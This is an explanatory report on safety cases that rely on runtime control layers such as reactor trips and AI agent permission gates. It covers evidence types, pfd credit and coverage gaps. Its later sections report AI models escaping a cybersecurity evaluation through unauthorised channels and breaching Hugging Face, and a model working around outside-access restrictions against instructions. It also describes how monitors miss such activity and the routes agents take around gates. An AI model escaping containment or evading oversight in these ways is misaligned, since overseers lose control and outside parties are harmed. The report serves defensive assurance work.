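# Whether runtime control layers count as assurance evidence in safety cases

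## Safety cases, runtime control layers and what counts as evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice grew out of the nuclear industry and spread to others, including chemicals, aviation and defence. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) gave the safety case a general form, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies almost the same definition to frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day.

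Many safety cases rely partly on a runtime control layer, which is equipment or software, separate from the system it guards, that checks the system's behaviour during operation and can block, stop or limit it. Examples include a reactor trip system and a permission gate around an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out tasks through software tools). Bishop and Bloomfield note that when a design includes a barrier that limits dangerous failures in the rest of the system, the safety argument can concentrate on the barrier's reliability. A company that cannot show that its plant or AI model always behaves well may still be able to show that one simple device stops it in time. It is harder to say whether the device counts as evidence of safety, because safety engineers use the word "evidence" more narrowly than most people do.

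### Claim, argument and evidence

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks its inspectors to look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) defines a claim as a statement that can be shown to be true or false with appropriate confidence. Evidence is the set of facts that gives confidence in the claim. The argument explains why those facts support the claim and states its assumptions. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, trace the scheme to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished the facts behind a claim, the general rule that connects them to the claim, and the grounds for trusting that rule. In a safety case, the argument includes both the rule and the grounds for trusting it.

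Bishop and colleagues mention a plant that has to shut down when its temperature exceeds 500 degrees, and a trip rule under which any two high temperature readings produce a shutdown signal. A short safety case could combine the two. The claim would be that the plant shuts down whenever its temperature exceeds 500 degrees. The argument would be that the claim holds because the sensors read the temperature correctly, two high readings always produce the signal, and the signal always shuts the plant down. The evidence would be sensor calibration results, tests in which engineers feed in high readings and check for the signal, and timed trials of the shutdown equipment.

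Each step in that argument is itself a claim and needs its own support. In Bishop and Bloomfield's structure, the evidence at one level may be an established fact, an assumption, or a sub-claim supported by a further argument. Arguments can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. A deterministic argument shows that, given certain assumptions, the hazard cannot occur, for instance because a plant never holds enough of two chemicals to explode. A probabilistic argument combines failure rates. A qualitative argument relies on compliance with standards or good practice. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and either to qualitative ones.

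Even a deterministic argument depends on its assumptions. In one study that Bishop and Bloomfield describe, engineers modelled a boiler mathematically and showed that the control design kept the water level within limits, provided that the components failed only in certain ways. Nothing else in the case protected against that assumption being wrong. They concluded that the boiler should ideally have an independent safety system to cover the remaining doubt, which is a typical use of a runtime control layer.

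ONR says evidence has no value unless the safety case links it to a claim. Its inspectors ask whether each piece of evidence gives compelling support for the claim "rather than just information", and whether it matches the real-world situation.

### Detection, decision and action

The nearest term in nuclear regulation to a runtime control layer is "safety system". ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) defines it as a system that acts in response to a fault to protect against a radiological consequence. The definition covers the parts that detect the fault, decide what to do and act, along with any supporting service, such as a power supply, whose failure could impair them. Maintenance, testing and calibration also count as supporting services.

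Software layers have the same parts. The position paper *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that buys supplies for a company and may order only from approved vendors. The layer detects by reading the vendor's identity in the proposed order, decides by comparing it with the approved list, and acts by refusing to create the order if the vendor isn't listed. Evidence that one part works doesn't show that the others do. A company might measure its detector carefully and still not know whether a refusal reaches the purchasing system before the order goes out.

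ONR distinguishes safety systems from ordinary controls by their function. A safety system responds to a fault and has no role in normal operation, so removing its safety function would not disturb normal operation. ONR's guide compares it to a net under a tightrope walker, which can be taken away without affecting a normal walk. An interlock that keeps a shield door shut when gamma radiation is high passes this test, because an attempt to open the door then means that something has already gone wrong. A standby fan that starts when the main fan stops is harder to classify. It responds to a fault, but it only restores normal ventilation, and ONR prefers to treat the two fans as one control system.

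The test separates two similar controls on Koch's purchasing agent. Without the approved-vendor check, legitimate orders would continue as before, so the check behaves like a safety system. The agent also needs human approval for any purchase above 5,000 euros. This step is closer to a normal control, even though it can block an order, because large purchases are ordinary events and approving them is part of how the company buys things. The difference matters to a reviewer because staff use a normal control every week and notice when it breaks, while a safety system can be broken for months before it is needed.

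The definition of a safety system is purely functional, as ONR points out, and implies no standard of reliability, so a system can pass the test and still be poor.

### Blocking, alerting and recording

Some layers block an action outright, and others alert a person. ONR classifies alarms by when they sound and what they prompt staff to do. An alarm that sounds within the normal operating range and prompts staff to adjust something belongs to the control system. An alarm that sounds when a reading leaves its expected range and prompts staff to take the necessary safety action is a safety system. The staff are then part of the layer, so the safety case also needs evidence that they will notice the alarm, understand it and act in time. ONR wants automatic action wherever possible, because showing that people will respond reliably throughout a plant's life is usually very onerous.

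OpenAI was using an arrangement of this kind in August 2026. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes it, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The whole process can therefore take an hour, which may be fast enough to interrupt a slow intrusion but is too slow to stop an action that does its damage in seconds.

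A recorder consulted only afterwards has no action part, since it neither blocks nor alerts. It is therefore not a runtime control layer, though its logs may be useful evidence about one.

### Demands and the probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the layer has to act to prevent harm. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the layer then fails to act. An analyst multiplies the frequency of demands by the pfd to estimate how often the layer will fail to prevent harm. If faults push the example plant past 500 degrees once in ten years, and the trip system fails on one demand in a hundred, the plant overheats without shutting down about once in a thousand years. The calculation assumes that whatever made the plant overheat did not also disable the trip system.

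Several faults may call for the same protection. ONR tells its inspectors to check that the analysis adds the frequencies of these faults together, so that a significant event can't be split into parts that each look negligible. The count must also include demands that the layer handles successfully. If a radiation monitor checks a cell before staff go in, the analysis should start from attempts to enter. An analyst who starts from actual entries, and treats a miss by the monitor as a background condition, has hidden a safety system inside the demand frequency. For an AI agent behind a permission gate, a demand is any harmful action that the agent attempts, whether or not the gate stops it.

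Whether a pfd is acceptable depends on how often the layer faces a demand. An agent that attempts one forbidden action a day places 365 demands a year on its gate, and a gate with a pfd of one in a hundred lets through three or four of them. For layers that face very frequent demands or act continuously, ONR uses the number of dangerous failures per year instead of a pfd.

### The measure and the evidence for it

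A runtime control layer is a safety measure, and assurance evidence is whatever shows that the measure works. Koch distinguishes guardrails, which intervene while an AI agent runs, from assurance evidence, which consists of the logs, audits and validation records that show which controls exist, whether they ran and what effect they had. In the purchasing example, the guardrail is the approved-vendor check, and the evidence is a signed trace of the vendor lookup, the decision and the order.

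People understandably confuse runtime controls with evidence, because a safety case may properly cite "the gate blocks orders to unapproved vendors" in support of "the agent cannot send money to a fraudster". The statement about the gate is a sub-claim, however. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's structure, a reviewer then asks what supports that sub-claim, and answering "we have a gate" only repeats it.

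Safety cases present four different things as evidence at that lower level: a design description, a record that the layer ran, test results, and operating history.

A design description supports claims about what the layer could do if it worked as designed. ONR expects a diagram and description of every safety system, along with evidence that its sensors can detect the condition in question as directly as possible. For example, a pressure difference across an orifice plate is an acceptable way to detect flow in a pipe because it tracks flow dependably, but pump speed would need special justification, since a pump can turn while nothing flows. A reviewer can catch that kind of mistake before the layer is built. With a formal proof attached, a design can even support a deterministic argument. But a design description cannot establish that the installed layer matches the drawing, that it still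 works, or that its designers were guarding against the right thing. ONR calls errors in the requirements specification common and easy to overlook, and if a layer faithfully implements a wrong specification, its own documents will not reveal the error.

Logs, signed traces and other execution records support only the narrower claim that the layer was running on a given occasion and reached a given decision. They help investigators after an incident and can reveal that someone has switched the layer off. However, they do not show whether an approval was correct, because the layer records the same entry when it approves a safe action as when it misses a harmful one. Ten thousand entries reading "allowed" could come from a perfect layer whose agent never attempted anything harmful, or from a layer that cannot recognise harmful actions at all.

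The only way to tell those two gates apart is to present the layer with demands and see what it does. Test results can show accuracy, response time and, with enough trials, a failure rate, but these results depend on the choice of inputs. In the software model that Bishop and Bloomfield use, reliability depends on the number, size and location of a program's faults and on the inputs it receives in service, so a change in inputs can radically alter the failure rate even if the program stays the same. A pfd from testing therefore holds for demands like the tested ones, and may be a poor guide to how the layer performs against an adversary who looks for inputs the testers left out. Koch cites work on a similar problem in AI, where a model's safe behaviour in text does not reliably carry over to the actions it takes through tools.

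Operating history is useful because the inputs are real. One study that Bishop and Bloomfield report relied on it, tracking the faults that a manufacturer fixed in a small industrial controller that sold in the thousands every year. The manufacturer fixed none in the second year after release, and since so many units were in use, they took this to indicate extremely high reliability. Small peaks followed in later years, which they suspected came from new features. A large and complex controller showed no such decline. It sold fewer units, so faults took longer to surface, and it probably had more of them to begin with. A clean record thus supports a reliability claim only if the design stays stable and is heavily used. For a runtime control layer, the relevant measure of use is the number of demands, and hours in service are a poor substitute. A trip system that has met no demand in ten years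 will have no recorded failures to trip, but it has not been shown to work on a real demand.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Work on AI agents in 2026 produced an unusually pure specimen of execution evidence. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, start from a problem of trust. A person who uses somebody else's agent online cannot tell whether it runs the guardrail that its developer advertises. The developer may have misconfigured the guardrail or skipped it, and may have good commercial reasons for keeping the agent's internals private. Their method relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a computer that can sign a statement about the code inside it. It works as follows:

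1. The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into the protected area, and the hardware takes a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
2. The developer then adds the private agent, whose inputs, outputs and tool calls all pass through the public program.
3. For each response, the hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint of the program and a hash of the user's input and the response.
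4. The user checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the published guardrail, and confirms that the second hash matches the conversation.

Jin and colleagues tried to cheat their own system by altering the guardrail code (10 trials), the signed document (100 trials) and the response (100 trials). The user's check caught every attempt. With the system in place, running the guardrail and generating responses took roughly 25% to 38% longer and required a computer that cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one.

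They also found that Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe content in examples from the ToxicChat dataset. The remaining 46% would have reached the user with a valid proof attached. If each unsafe item counts as a demand, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.46, though only for demands that resemble the dataset.

There are other gaps besides accuracy. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can practise against it until harmful responses get through. A flaw in the public program might also let the agent run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only plain prompts that cannot execute. In their experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the proof covered only the code that called the service, and users had to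 decide for themselves whether to trust the service.

The proof is still useful in a safety case because it can link a guardrail's test results to the deployed agent. Even thorough tests of a published guardrail are of little help to a user who suspects that the agent runs a weakened copy, and a signed proof removes that doubt. The proof has this use only if someone has tested the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore advise users to demand proofs only for guardrails that research, shared benchmarks and staged attacks have established as best practice, and they warn developers against advertising proof of execution as proof of safety.

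These distinctions became urgent in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documentation.

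## Deciding how much risk reduction to claim for the layer

A safety case that relies on a runtime control layer has to quantify how much risk the layer removes. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) that the layer needs for the whole arrangement to be safe enough is easily confused with the pfd that a reviewer will let the safety case claim. Engineers call the risk reduction that the reviewer allows "credit". If the credit is less than the risk reduction needed, the owner has to add protection, cut the number of demands or leave the system switched off.

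ONR's guide on safety systems covers both figures. ONR wrote it for nuclear sites, so its limits illustrate the reasoning for an AI gate but are not rules for one.

Suppose a company's AI agent maintains a customer database. About 20 times a year, the agent proposes a command that would destroy data, such as deleting a table still in use. A gate between the agent and the database reads each command and refuses the destructive ones. The owner can tolerate one destructive command getting through in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. If both numbers are right, the gate may let through no more than one destructive command in a thousand (0.02 / 20 = 0.001).

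### Listing the faults

ONR expects a safety case to include a fault schedule, which lists every postulated fault and hazard with unacceptable consequences. Each entry gives the fault's frequency and consequences, the protection against it, the safety class of that protection, and the overall claim made for it. In a draft revision of the principles behind the guide, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR also asks for the frequency of the fault sequence after accounting for the protection.

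The database agent's schedule might contain four entries: misreading a request to tidy up old records (nine times a year), mistaking the live database for a test copy (six), obeying a malicious instruction planted in a file (three), and deleting tables to recover from a failed update (two). The same gate has to stop all four, so the analyst adds the rates and gets 20 a year.

Listing these faults separately would understate the risk reduction the gate must provide. Suppose the database has 1,000 tables, all equally likely to be hit, and the analyst lists the loss of each table as a separate fault. Each fault then has a frequency of 0.02 a year, which the owner has already accepted, so the analyst would conclude that the company needs no gate, even though it would lose a table 20 times a year without one. ONR calls this "salami slicing", and the draft principles also rule it out.

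The schedule should also include harm that the layer itself causes. ONR warns that safety systems can create new hazards, particularly when they operate at the wrong time or in unexpected ways. For example, the database gate might block the second half of a legitimate repair and leave the records worse than before. This would be a spurious action, meaning an intervention when no demand exists, and a low pfd does not prevent it.

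### Judging harm and frequency with the layer ignored

ONR starts from the "unprotected plant". The analyst works out what each fault would do, and how often it would arise, if the safety systems were absent and the ordinary controls gave no help. Otherwise the analyst could credit the layer twice, once in a milder estimate of the harm and again in the layer's probability of failure on demand. ONR makes an exception for substantial passive items such as shielding, if their presence is guaranteed, the fault cannot damage them, and they work just by being there.

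Nightly backups can reduce the harm from a deleted table to a day's outage. When a measure reduces harm after the event, ONR has the analyst consider the fault twice, at the same demand frequency. One version treats the backup as another safety system that may fail, with permanent loss as the outcome. In the other, the backup works and the outcome is the outage. Each outcome has its own tolerable frequency. Each further measure of this kind doubles the number of versions, although ONR says that plants seldom have more than two such measures. In the database example, the backup does not relax the requirement on the gate, because the owner's limit of 0.02 covers any execution, whether or not the data can be restored.

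The demand frequency can be lower than the fault frequency if harm also requires a condition independent of the fault. ONR's example is a fuel rod that has had only a short time to cool. If picking up such a rod is dangerous, the analyst may multiply the number of rods processed each year by the proportion that are short-cooled, because that proportion doesn't depend on picking one up. Where a condition depends on what people are doing, ONR wants a generous margin, since habits change without anybody revising the safety analysis.

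It is not always clear whether something is a background condition or a layer of protection. For example, staff might often spot a bad database command in the queue and cancel it. ONR advises treating such a feature as a safety system when in doubt. If the feature really is an independent condition, this doesn't change the final accident frequency. If it is a layer, listing it as one means the analyst has to look for parts it shares with the other layers. The staff and the gate might both rely on the same command feed, in which case a fault in the feed could stop both from catching a bad command.

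When an accident requires two failures, analysts can easily count only one of the two orders in which they can happen. Suppose a tank boils over only when its heater is stuck on and its cooling water is off. The heater sticks twice a year, and the cooling is off 1% of the time, which gives 0.02 accidents a year. But the cooling may also fail while the heater is already stuck. If the cooling fails four times a year and the heater is stuck 0.5% of the time, that adds another 0.02. ONR's rule is to add the frequencies for both orders, which gives 0.04 accidents a year, and to allow for any link between the two failures.

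An annual average can also obscure short periods of higher risk. If ten of the agent's 20 proposals come during a two-week data migration, the demand rate on the gate during the migration is equivalent to 260 a year. ONR wants the risk calculated for the worst circumstances that might prevail as well as for the year. In the draft principles, ONR adds that a case for a period of heightened risk should not rely solely on averaging the risk over a longer time.

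### Deriving the required pfd

The required pfd is the tolerable accident frequency divided by the demand frequency. For risks to the public, ONR generally expects each fault sequence to stay below a tenth of the total tolerable frequency for accidents of that severity, so that no single class of accident dominates the risk.

This puts the threshold for a single class of accident at one in 10 million a year for the worst band, doses above one sievert to someone off the site. If the demand frequency is below the threshold, the plant needs no special safety system, subject to the general duty in UK law to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. A fault in the same band that occurred once in a hundred years would need protection with a pfd of 0.00001 to meet the threshold. ONR then has the analyst add up all the sequences, including the very rare ones, because a plant can pass every individual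 test and still carry too much risk overall.

The database owner therefore has to say what the 0.02 covers. If it is the limit for this one kind of accident, the gate needs a pfd of 0.001. If it is the limit for every way the company might lose customer data, and the owner applies ONR's one-tenth rule, the agent's share falls to 0.002 a year and the gate needs a pfd of 0.0001. The example assumes the first case.

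### How much protection a given pfd calls for

ONR links the required pfd to the design it expects. Redundancy means having two or more ways to perform the safety function, so that one can fail. Diversity means they work differently, so that one flaw is unlikely to defeat them all. The "design basis" is the set of faults that the plant must be shown, by conservative analysis, to withstand. A fault inside the plant may be included if the demand frequency is above one in 100,000 a year and the consequences are serious enough.

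| Combined pfd required | What ONR expects |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or higher, for faults outside the design basis | One good-quality channel |
| 0.01 to 0.0001, or any fault within the design basis | At least two redundant means of comparable reliability, with no single failure able to defeat the function |
| 0.0001 to 0.000001 | Redundant means that are also diverse, with a detailed analysis of common-cause failure |
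| Below 0.000001 | More redundant and diverse systems and more rigorous analysis, or preferably a design that avoids the need |

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables two or more supposedly separate protections at once. Even in the second row, the analyst must show that the layer's vulnerability to such failures is small compared with the claimed pfd.

ONR intends the rows as fixed points on a sliding scale and accepts justified variations. The depth of analysis it expects depends on how cautious the assumed pfd is. If the case assumes a pfd far worse than the equipment is likely to have, a knowledgeable inspection should be enough. If the assumed pfd leaves little or no margin, ONR wants a recognised formal technique, such as a systematic study of each component's failure modes, and an independent check of the result.

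At 0.001, the database gate falls in the second row, so one gate would not be enough on this scale, however well the company built it. The same figure would put the gate at the threshold of Class 1, the highest of ONR's three classes, which covers 0.001 to 0.00001. For computer-based systems, ONR refers inspectors to the corresponding table in its companion guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023).

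### Limits on credit

Showing that a safety case needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 does not justify claiming that figure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors several limits on how much risk reduction a licensee (the company that holds the nuclear site licence) can claim, though the licensee can try to justify exceeding most of them.

A layer gets no credit if the fault it guards against could also disable it, unless the licensee shows that the link cannot affect the layer's operation. If a layer shares components only with a system whose failure doesn't cause the fault, it gets a pfd of the order of 0.1. ONR's reasons are that the other system may affect the layer in unforeseen ways, and that someone may later change that system without realising that the layer depends on it. Where a case needs two independent layers to reach its target, at least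 one should share no components in this way.

ONR applies the same limit, of the order of 0.1, to complex technology, but here it specifies that the phrase means 0.3, which makes a considerable difference in practice. ONR also advises against relying solely on software for faults that require a pfd below 0.0001.

ONR notes in the draft principles that redundant copies of one design cannot protect against errors in design, software, manufacture or maintenance, so the possibility of a common-cause failure limits overall reliability however many copies the plant has. A claim better than 0.001 without diversity needs a justification, and the normal limit is 0.0001, though ONR might exceptionally consider 0.00001.

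The limit for complex technology might not apply to a simple software gate. ONR describes a microprocessor that reads a temperature, compares it with a stored limit and sets an output, and says that such a program can hardly be considered complex. A database gate that blocks every delete command resembles this device, unlike one that uses a language model to judge whether a command looks destructive given what the agent seems to be trying to do. The language-model gate may well make fewer mistakes on ordinary commands, but a reviewer would have much less basis for understanding how it behaves on unusual ones.

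If the database gate gets a credit of 0.1, two of the 20 destructive commands still get through each year, a hundred times more than the owner can tolerate. Adding independent layers with the same credit reduces the number as follows:

| Independent layers | Executions a year at 0.1 each | Executions a year at 0.3 each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 6 |
| Two | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Three | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Two layers that each have a 0.1 probability of failure on demand would still allow one execution in five years, ten times the target. Three would meet the target exactly. If each layer's failure probability were 0.3, the owner would need six. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, which becomes less plausible as more are added. If one demand in a hundred defeats every layer for the same reason, one execution in five years would remain even with a dozen layers.

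ONR is wary of stacks of weak layers, partly for this reason. Inspectors should assume that common-cause failures are present unless the licensee can clearly rule them out. The licensee should also guarantee that no layer will knowingly be out of service when a demand can occur, and should have a way to keep people aware of each layer's importance, since one layer among several is easy to overlook.

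The owner can also reduce the demand frequency, which is how often the agent proposes a destructive command. With one layer at 0.1, the case meets its target if this happens no more than once in five years. With two layers, the limit is twice a year. In the draft principles, ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it, partly because elimination reduces reliance on safety systems. Here that could mean giving the agent a database account that cannot delete anything. The owner should be more careful about claiming a lower demand frequency because of the agent's ordinary controls. ONR's guide calls for extreme conservatism when a case relies on several of these controls, because they tend to be more complex than safety systems and their designers work to less rigorous standards.

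### Dependability and dependence

An engineer who has tested a gate thousands of times and seen it fail once will find a credit of 0.1 insulting. ONR believes that many disputes between licensees and regulators come from confusing dependability with dependence. Dependability is the degree to which people could rely on a system, while dependence is the degree to which they do. Because nobody knows a system's true reliability exactly, its dependability has to exceed people's dependence on it by a safety margin that should grow with the uncertainty.

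ONR uses its figure to test whether the plant would still be adequately safe if this particular system turned out to be that unreliable, which is unlikely but not inconceivable. Licensees often take the figure as an estimate of how reliable such systems really are, and object that nobody could rely on complex systems if they failed that often. ONR agrees that they would be right if the figure were an estimate. But even if ninety-nine other systems of the type work well, the one protecting against this fault could be what ONR calls "the rogue", and the reliability of the others would not prevent an accident.

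Suppose 100 companies have gates like the one on the database, each facing 20 demands a year. Ninety-nine gates have a pfd of 0.0001, and one has a hidden flaw and a pfd of 0.05. Across all 100 companies there are about 1.2 executions a year, or 0.012 per company, which is within the limit of 0.02. A licensee who reasons from averages would give the gates full credit, but the company with the flawed gate suffers about one execution a year and could not have known beforehand that its gate was flawed. In its reply, ONR goes beyond the average and requires each site to remain safe even if its own protection is the exception. This makes most sense where a single failure is catastrophic. The case for this pessimism is weaker for the database, where the owner could discover a flawed gate within a year or two after losing some tables.

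Licensees also complain that regulators readily give good credit to simple hard-wired devices, even though any one of them might also be a rogue. ONR answers that engineers know much more about how long such devices last before they fail. It is also easier to show that a proof test, which periodically tests the whole safety function, exercises everything in a simple device. A failure should therefore not persist beyond the next test. In complex software, the main worry is design faults. Nobody knows how long these take to become apparent, and the periodic tests do not reveal them.

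This answer also suggests that a complex layer could earn more credit through a long record of reliable behaviour. ONR is willing to trust a microprocessor that few people fully understand if it has such a record, just as it trusts a cable without asking for a theory of electrical conduction. The record must be for the same component, but manufacturers often change a chip's internals while keeping its function the same. A gate built on a hosted AI model has a similar problem if the supplier updates the model without changing its name. Credit is also harder to justify when designers put several safety functions on one processor, because the combined system is harder to understand and one fault can disable several functions.

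### Whether the limits are still current

The figures come from Issue 9.3 of ONR's guide, published in December 2024. That issue only extended the review date to December 2025, to allow time for consultation on a major update. The review date has passed and no later issue appears to have come out by early October 2026, so anyone who cites the limits in a live safety case should check with ONR first. The companion guide on computer-based systems is due for review in December 2026.

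The principles that the guide interprets are also about to change. The consultation on the draft closed on 18 September 2026. ONR (2026) intends to publish the final version by the end of the year, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December as the expected month. The draft replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems" to cover chips with configurable logic as well as conventional software. It still allows one layer to make up for a shortfall in another. If a licensee cannot demonstrate the reliability of a single system, ONR would let diverse systems share the target, provided that the design helps to show that they do not have the same systematic faults.

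## Finding the hazards, routes and moments the layer does not cover

Engineers usually measure a layer's pfd on demands that reach it, but some never reach it. A coverage gap is a hazard, a route to harm or a period of operation that the layer does not detect or cannot stop. The layer fails on every demand that falls into a gap, however reliable it is elsewhere.

The overall pfd therefore can't be lower than the fraction of demands that fall into gaps. If that fraction is g, and the layer fails on a fraction p of the other demands, the overall pfd is g + (1 − g)p. The database gate faced 20 destructive commands a year and needed a pfd of 0.001. Suppose tests show that p is 0.0005, but one destructive command in a hundred takes a path that the gate doesn't monitor. The overall pfd is then about 0.0105, ten times too high, and a perfect gate would only reduce it to 0.01. To meet the target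 even with a perfect gate, the owner would have to show that no more than one command in 50 years escapes through a gap.

More tests of the gate would not reveal this problem, because they consist of commands sent to the gate. To find gaps, a reviewer has to compare the layer with something outside it.

### Hazards the layer cannot detect

A reviewer can start with the fault schedule and ask, for each fault, what the layer would measure during the fault and whether that reading would differ from a normal one. ONR recommends configuration diagrams that show, for every protective measure, the parts that detect the fault, make the decision and end the fault sequence, and anything that could inhibit those parts. The reviewer can compare these diagrams with the schedule and mark each fault that the layer cannot detect.

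Suppose the database gate allows deletions in a test copy and refuses them in the live database, using a label that the agent attaches to its session to distinguish the two. The gate handles 14 of the year's 20 demands correctly. In the other six, the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and attaches the wrong label, so the gate allows the deletion. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is therefore at least 0.3, even though every component works.

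Applying ONR's rule that a sensor should measure the variable of concern as directly as possible would have exposed this problem. The label matches the database in thousands of ordinary sessions but is wrong in the dangerous ones, because the same mistake produces both the wrong label and the dangerous command. The gate should identify the server at the other end of the connection rather than rely on the label. ONR may accept a calculated value only if there is no direct means of measurement.

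Monitors for AI agents often rely on indirect signs, since nobody can directly measure whether a model is about to misbehave. OpenAI's system examines patterns in a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and its use of tools. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI also compares the agent's transcripts with network logs and other system records for sensitive work. If the hazard is an agent connecting to the internet, a network log is much more direct evidence of it than the agent's account of what it is doing.

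### Errors that pass every test

A gate can also do what its specification requires and still miss the hazard. Suppose the specification requires the gate to refuse any command that deletes a table in the live database. Engineers write 10,000 test commands that delete tables in different ways, and the gate refuses them all. An agent could still destroy the data by overwriting every record with blanks. The tests include no such command because the testers took their idea of a destructive command from the specification. More tests written from the same specification would have the same omission, even if an independent team wrote them.

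ONR therefore tells inspectors to seek a justification that the specification itself is correct, especially for complex systems that commissioning tests can't fully exercise. For the database, the justification would start from the loss of data and work backwards. The owner would list the ways records could become unusable, including deletion, overwriting, encryption with a lost key and damage to the backups, and check that the specification deals with each.

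Incidents are useful for this work because they can reveal hazards the designers did not imagine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from them. This method corrects a specification only after a failure has happened, so it works best when early use is limited enough that the failure does little harm.

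### Routes around the layer

Even a perfectly specified control layer cannot stop an action that does not pass through it. In computer security, the ideal is a reference monitor, which checks every access. To see how far a layer falls short of this, a reviewer can list every path by which the guarded system can act and check whether the layer covers it.

It helps the reviewer to make two lists, one starting from the database agent and one from the harm. The first covers the agent's tools, passwords and network connections, and any program that accepts its output as instructions. It might include the query tool that the gate guards, a scheduler that runs jobs overnight, and a shared folder. The second covers everyone and everything able to destroy the data. It might include the administrator's console, the backup software and an old reporting tool with forgotten deletion rights. If the backup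 software takes its settings from the shared folder, the agent has a path to the data that neither list would have revealed alone.

The owner then has to close each unguarded path, route it through the gate, or give it separate protection and an entry in the fault schedule. The list of unguarded paths should also include people, because an agent that cannot delete a table may be able to persuade an administrator to do it, and the gate might exempt administrators.

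The list also has to reflect how hard the guarded system will look for a way around the layer. OpenAI told its long-running model to post a benchmark's results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A clean record with those models would have been poor evidence that no usable route existed, because they had barely searched for one.

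Shared internal services are easy to leave off the list because they do not look like connections to the outside. A reviewer should ask what each service can reach and who else can use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after an incident in July 2026, the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges. It also designed its new network controls so that the compromise of one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. A reviewer can check a claim like this by assuming that the guarded system fully controls each service in turn, and working out what the system could reach from there.

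### Times when the layer is absent

The reviewer also needs a timeline of everything the guarded system does, including start-up, testing, maintenance and recovery from faults. Safety cases tend to describe normal operation, but the layer may be off or not yet installed during these other phases.

The July 2026 incident exposed a gap of this kind. OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation set the models difficult software exploitation tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran it with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. OpenAI relied on isolated test environments to contain them, but agents communicated through unauthorised channels and gained internet access.

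OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on this evaluation, although they already covered many of its frontier training runs and a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. These monitors read the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. OpenAI had also left out the safety classifiers and the automatic reviewer of actions that protect its commercial products. When it later applied these tools to recordings of the incident, it found that the chain-of-thought monitors were very effective at flagging the activity and that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

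The weakness, at least for detection, was therefore in where OpenAI had applied the monitors. A safety case could have cited accurate test results for them and still contained no evidence about this evaluation. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because it considered these the highest-risk workloads. That ranking seems reasonable for everyday work, but it was less suitable for an evaluation in which capable models were asked to attack software after OpenAI had removed other safeguards.

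Removing safeguards for a test can also increase the number of demands. OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT product. Leaving these out may have greatly raised the demand rate while the monitors were absent. A fault schedule should give such tests their own entries, because neither the normal demand frequency nor the normal protection applies to them.

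OpenAI has since widened its coverage. The table combines OpenAI's August accounts with The Tribune's description of the October arrangements in *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the models involved in the incident, GPT-6 Astra is a later and more capable model, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Period | Work that OpenAI monitored or required staff to monitor |
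|---|---|
| Before the July incident | Many frontier reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of internal coding-agent use |
| August 2026 | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all other use of Astra with tools |
| October 2026 | Every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads for models that OpenAI judges more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |

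A reviewer should ask which workloads fall outside "most" and who decides. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which creates a constant incentive to exempt some workloads. OpenAI has also adapted the system for some outside customers, but NDTV Profit reports that this version does not routinely pass flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. A safety case for a customer's agent therefore cannot rely on the human response that OpenAI describes for its own research.

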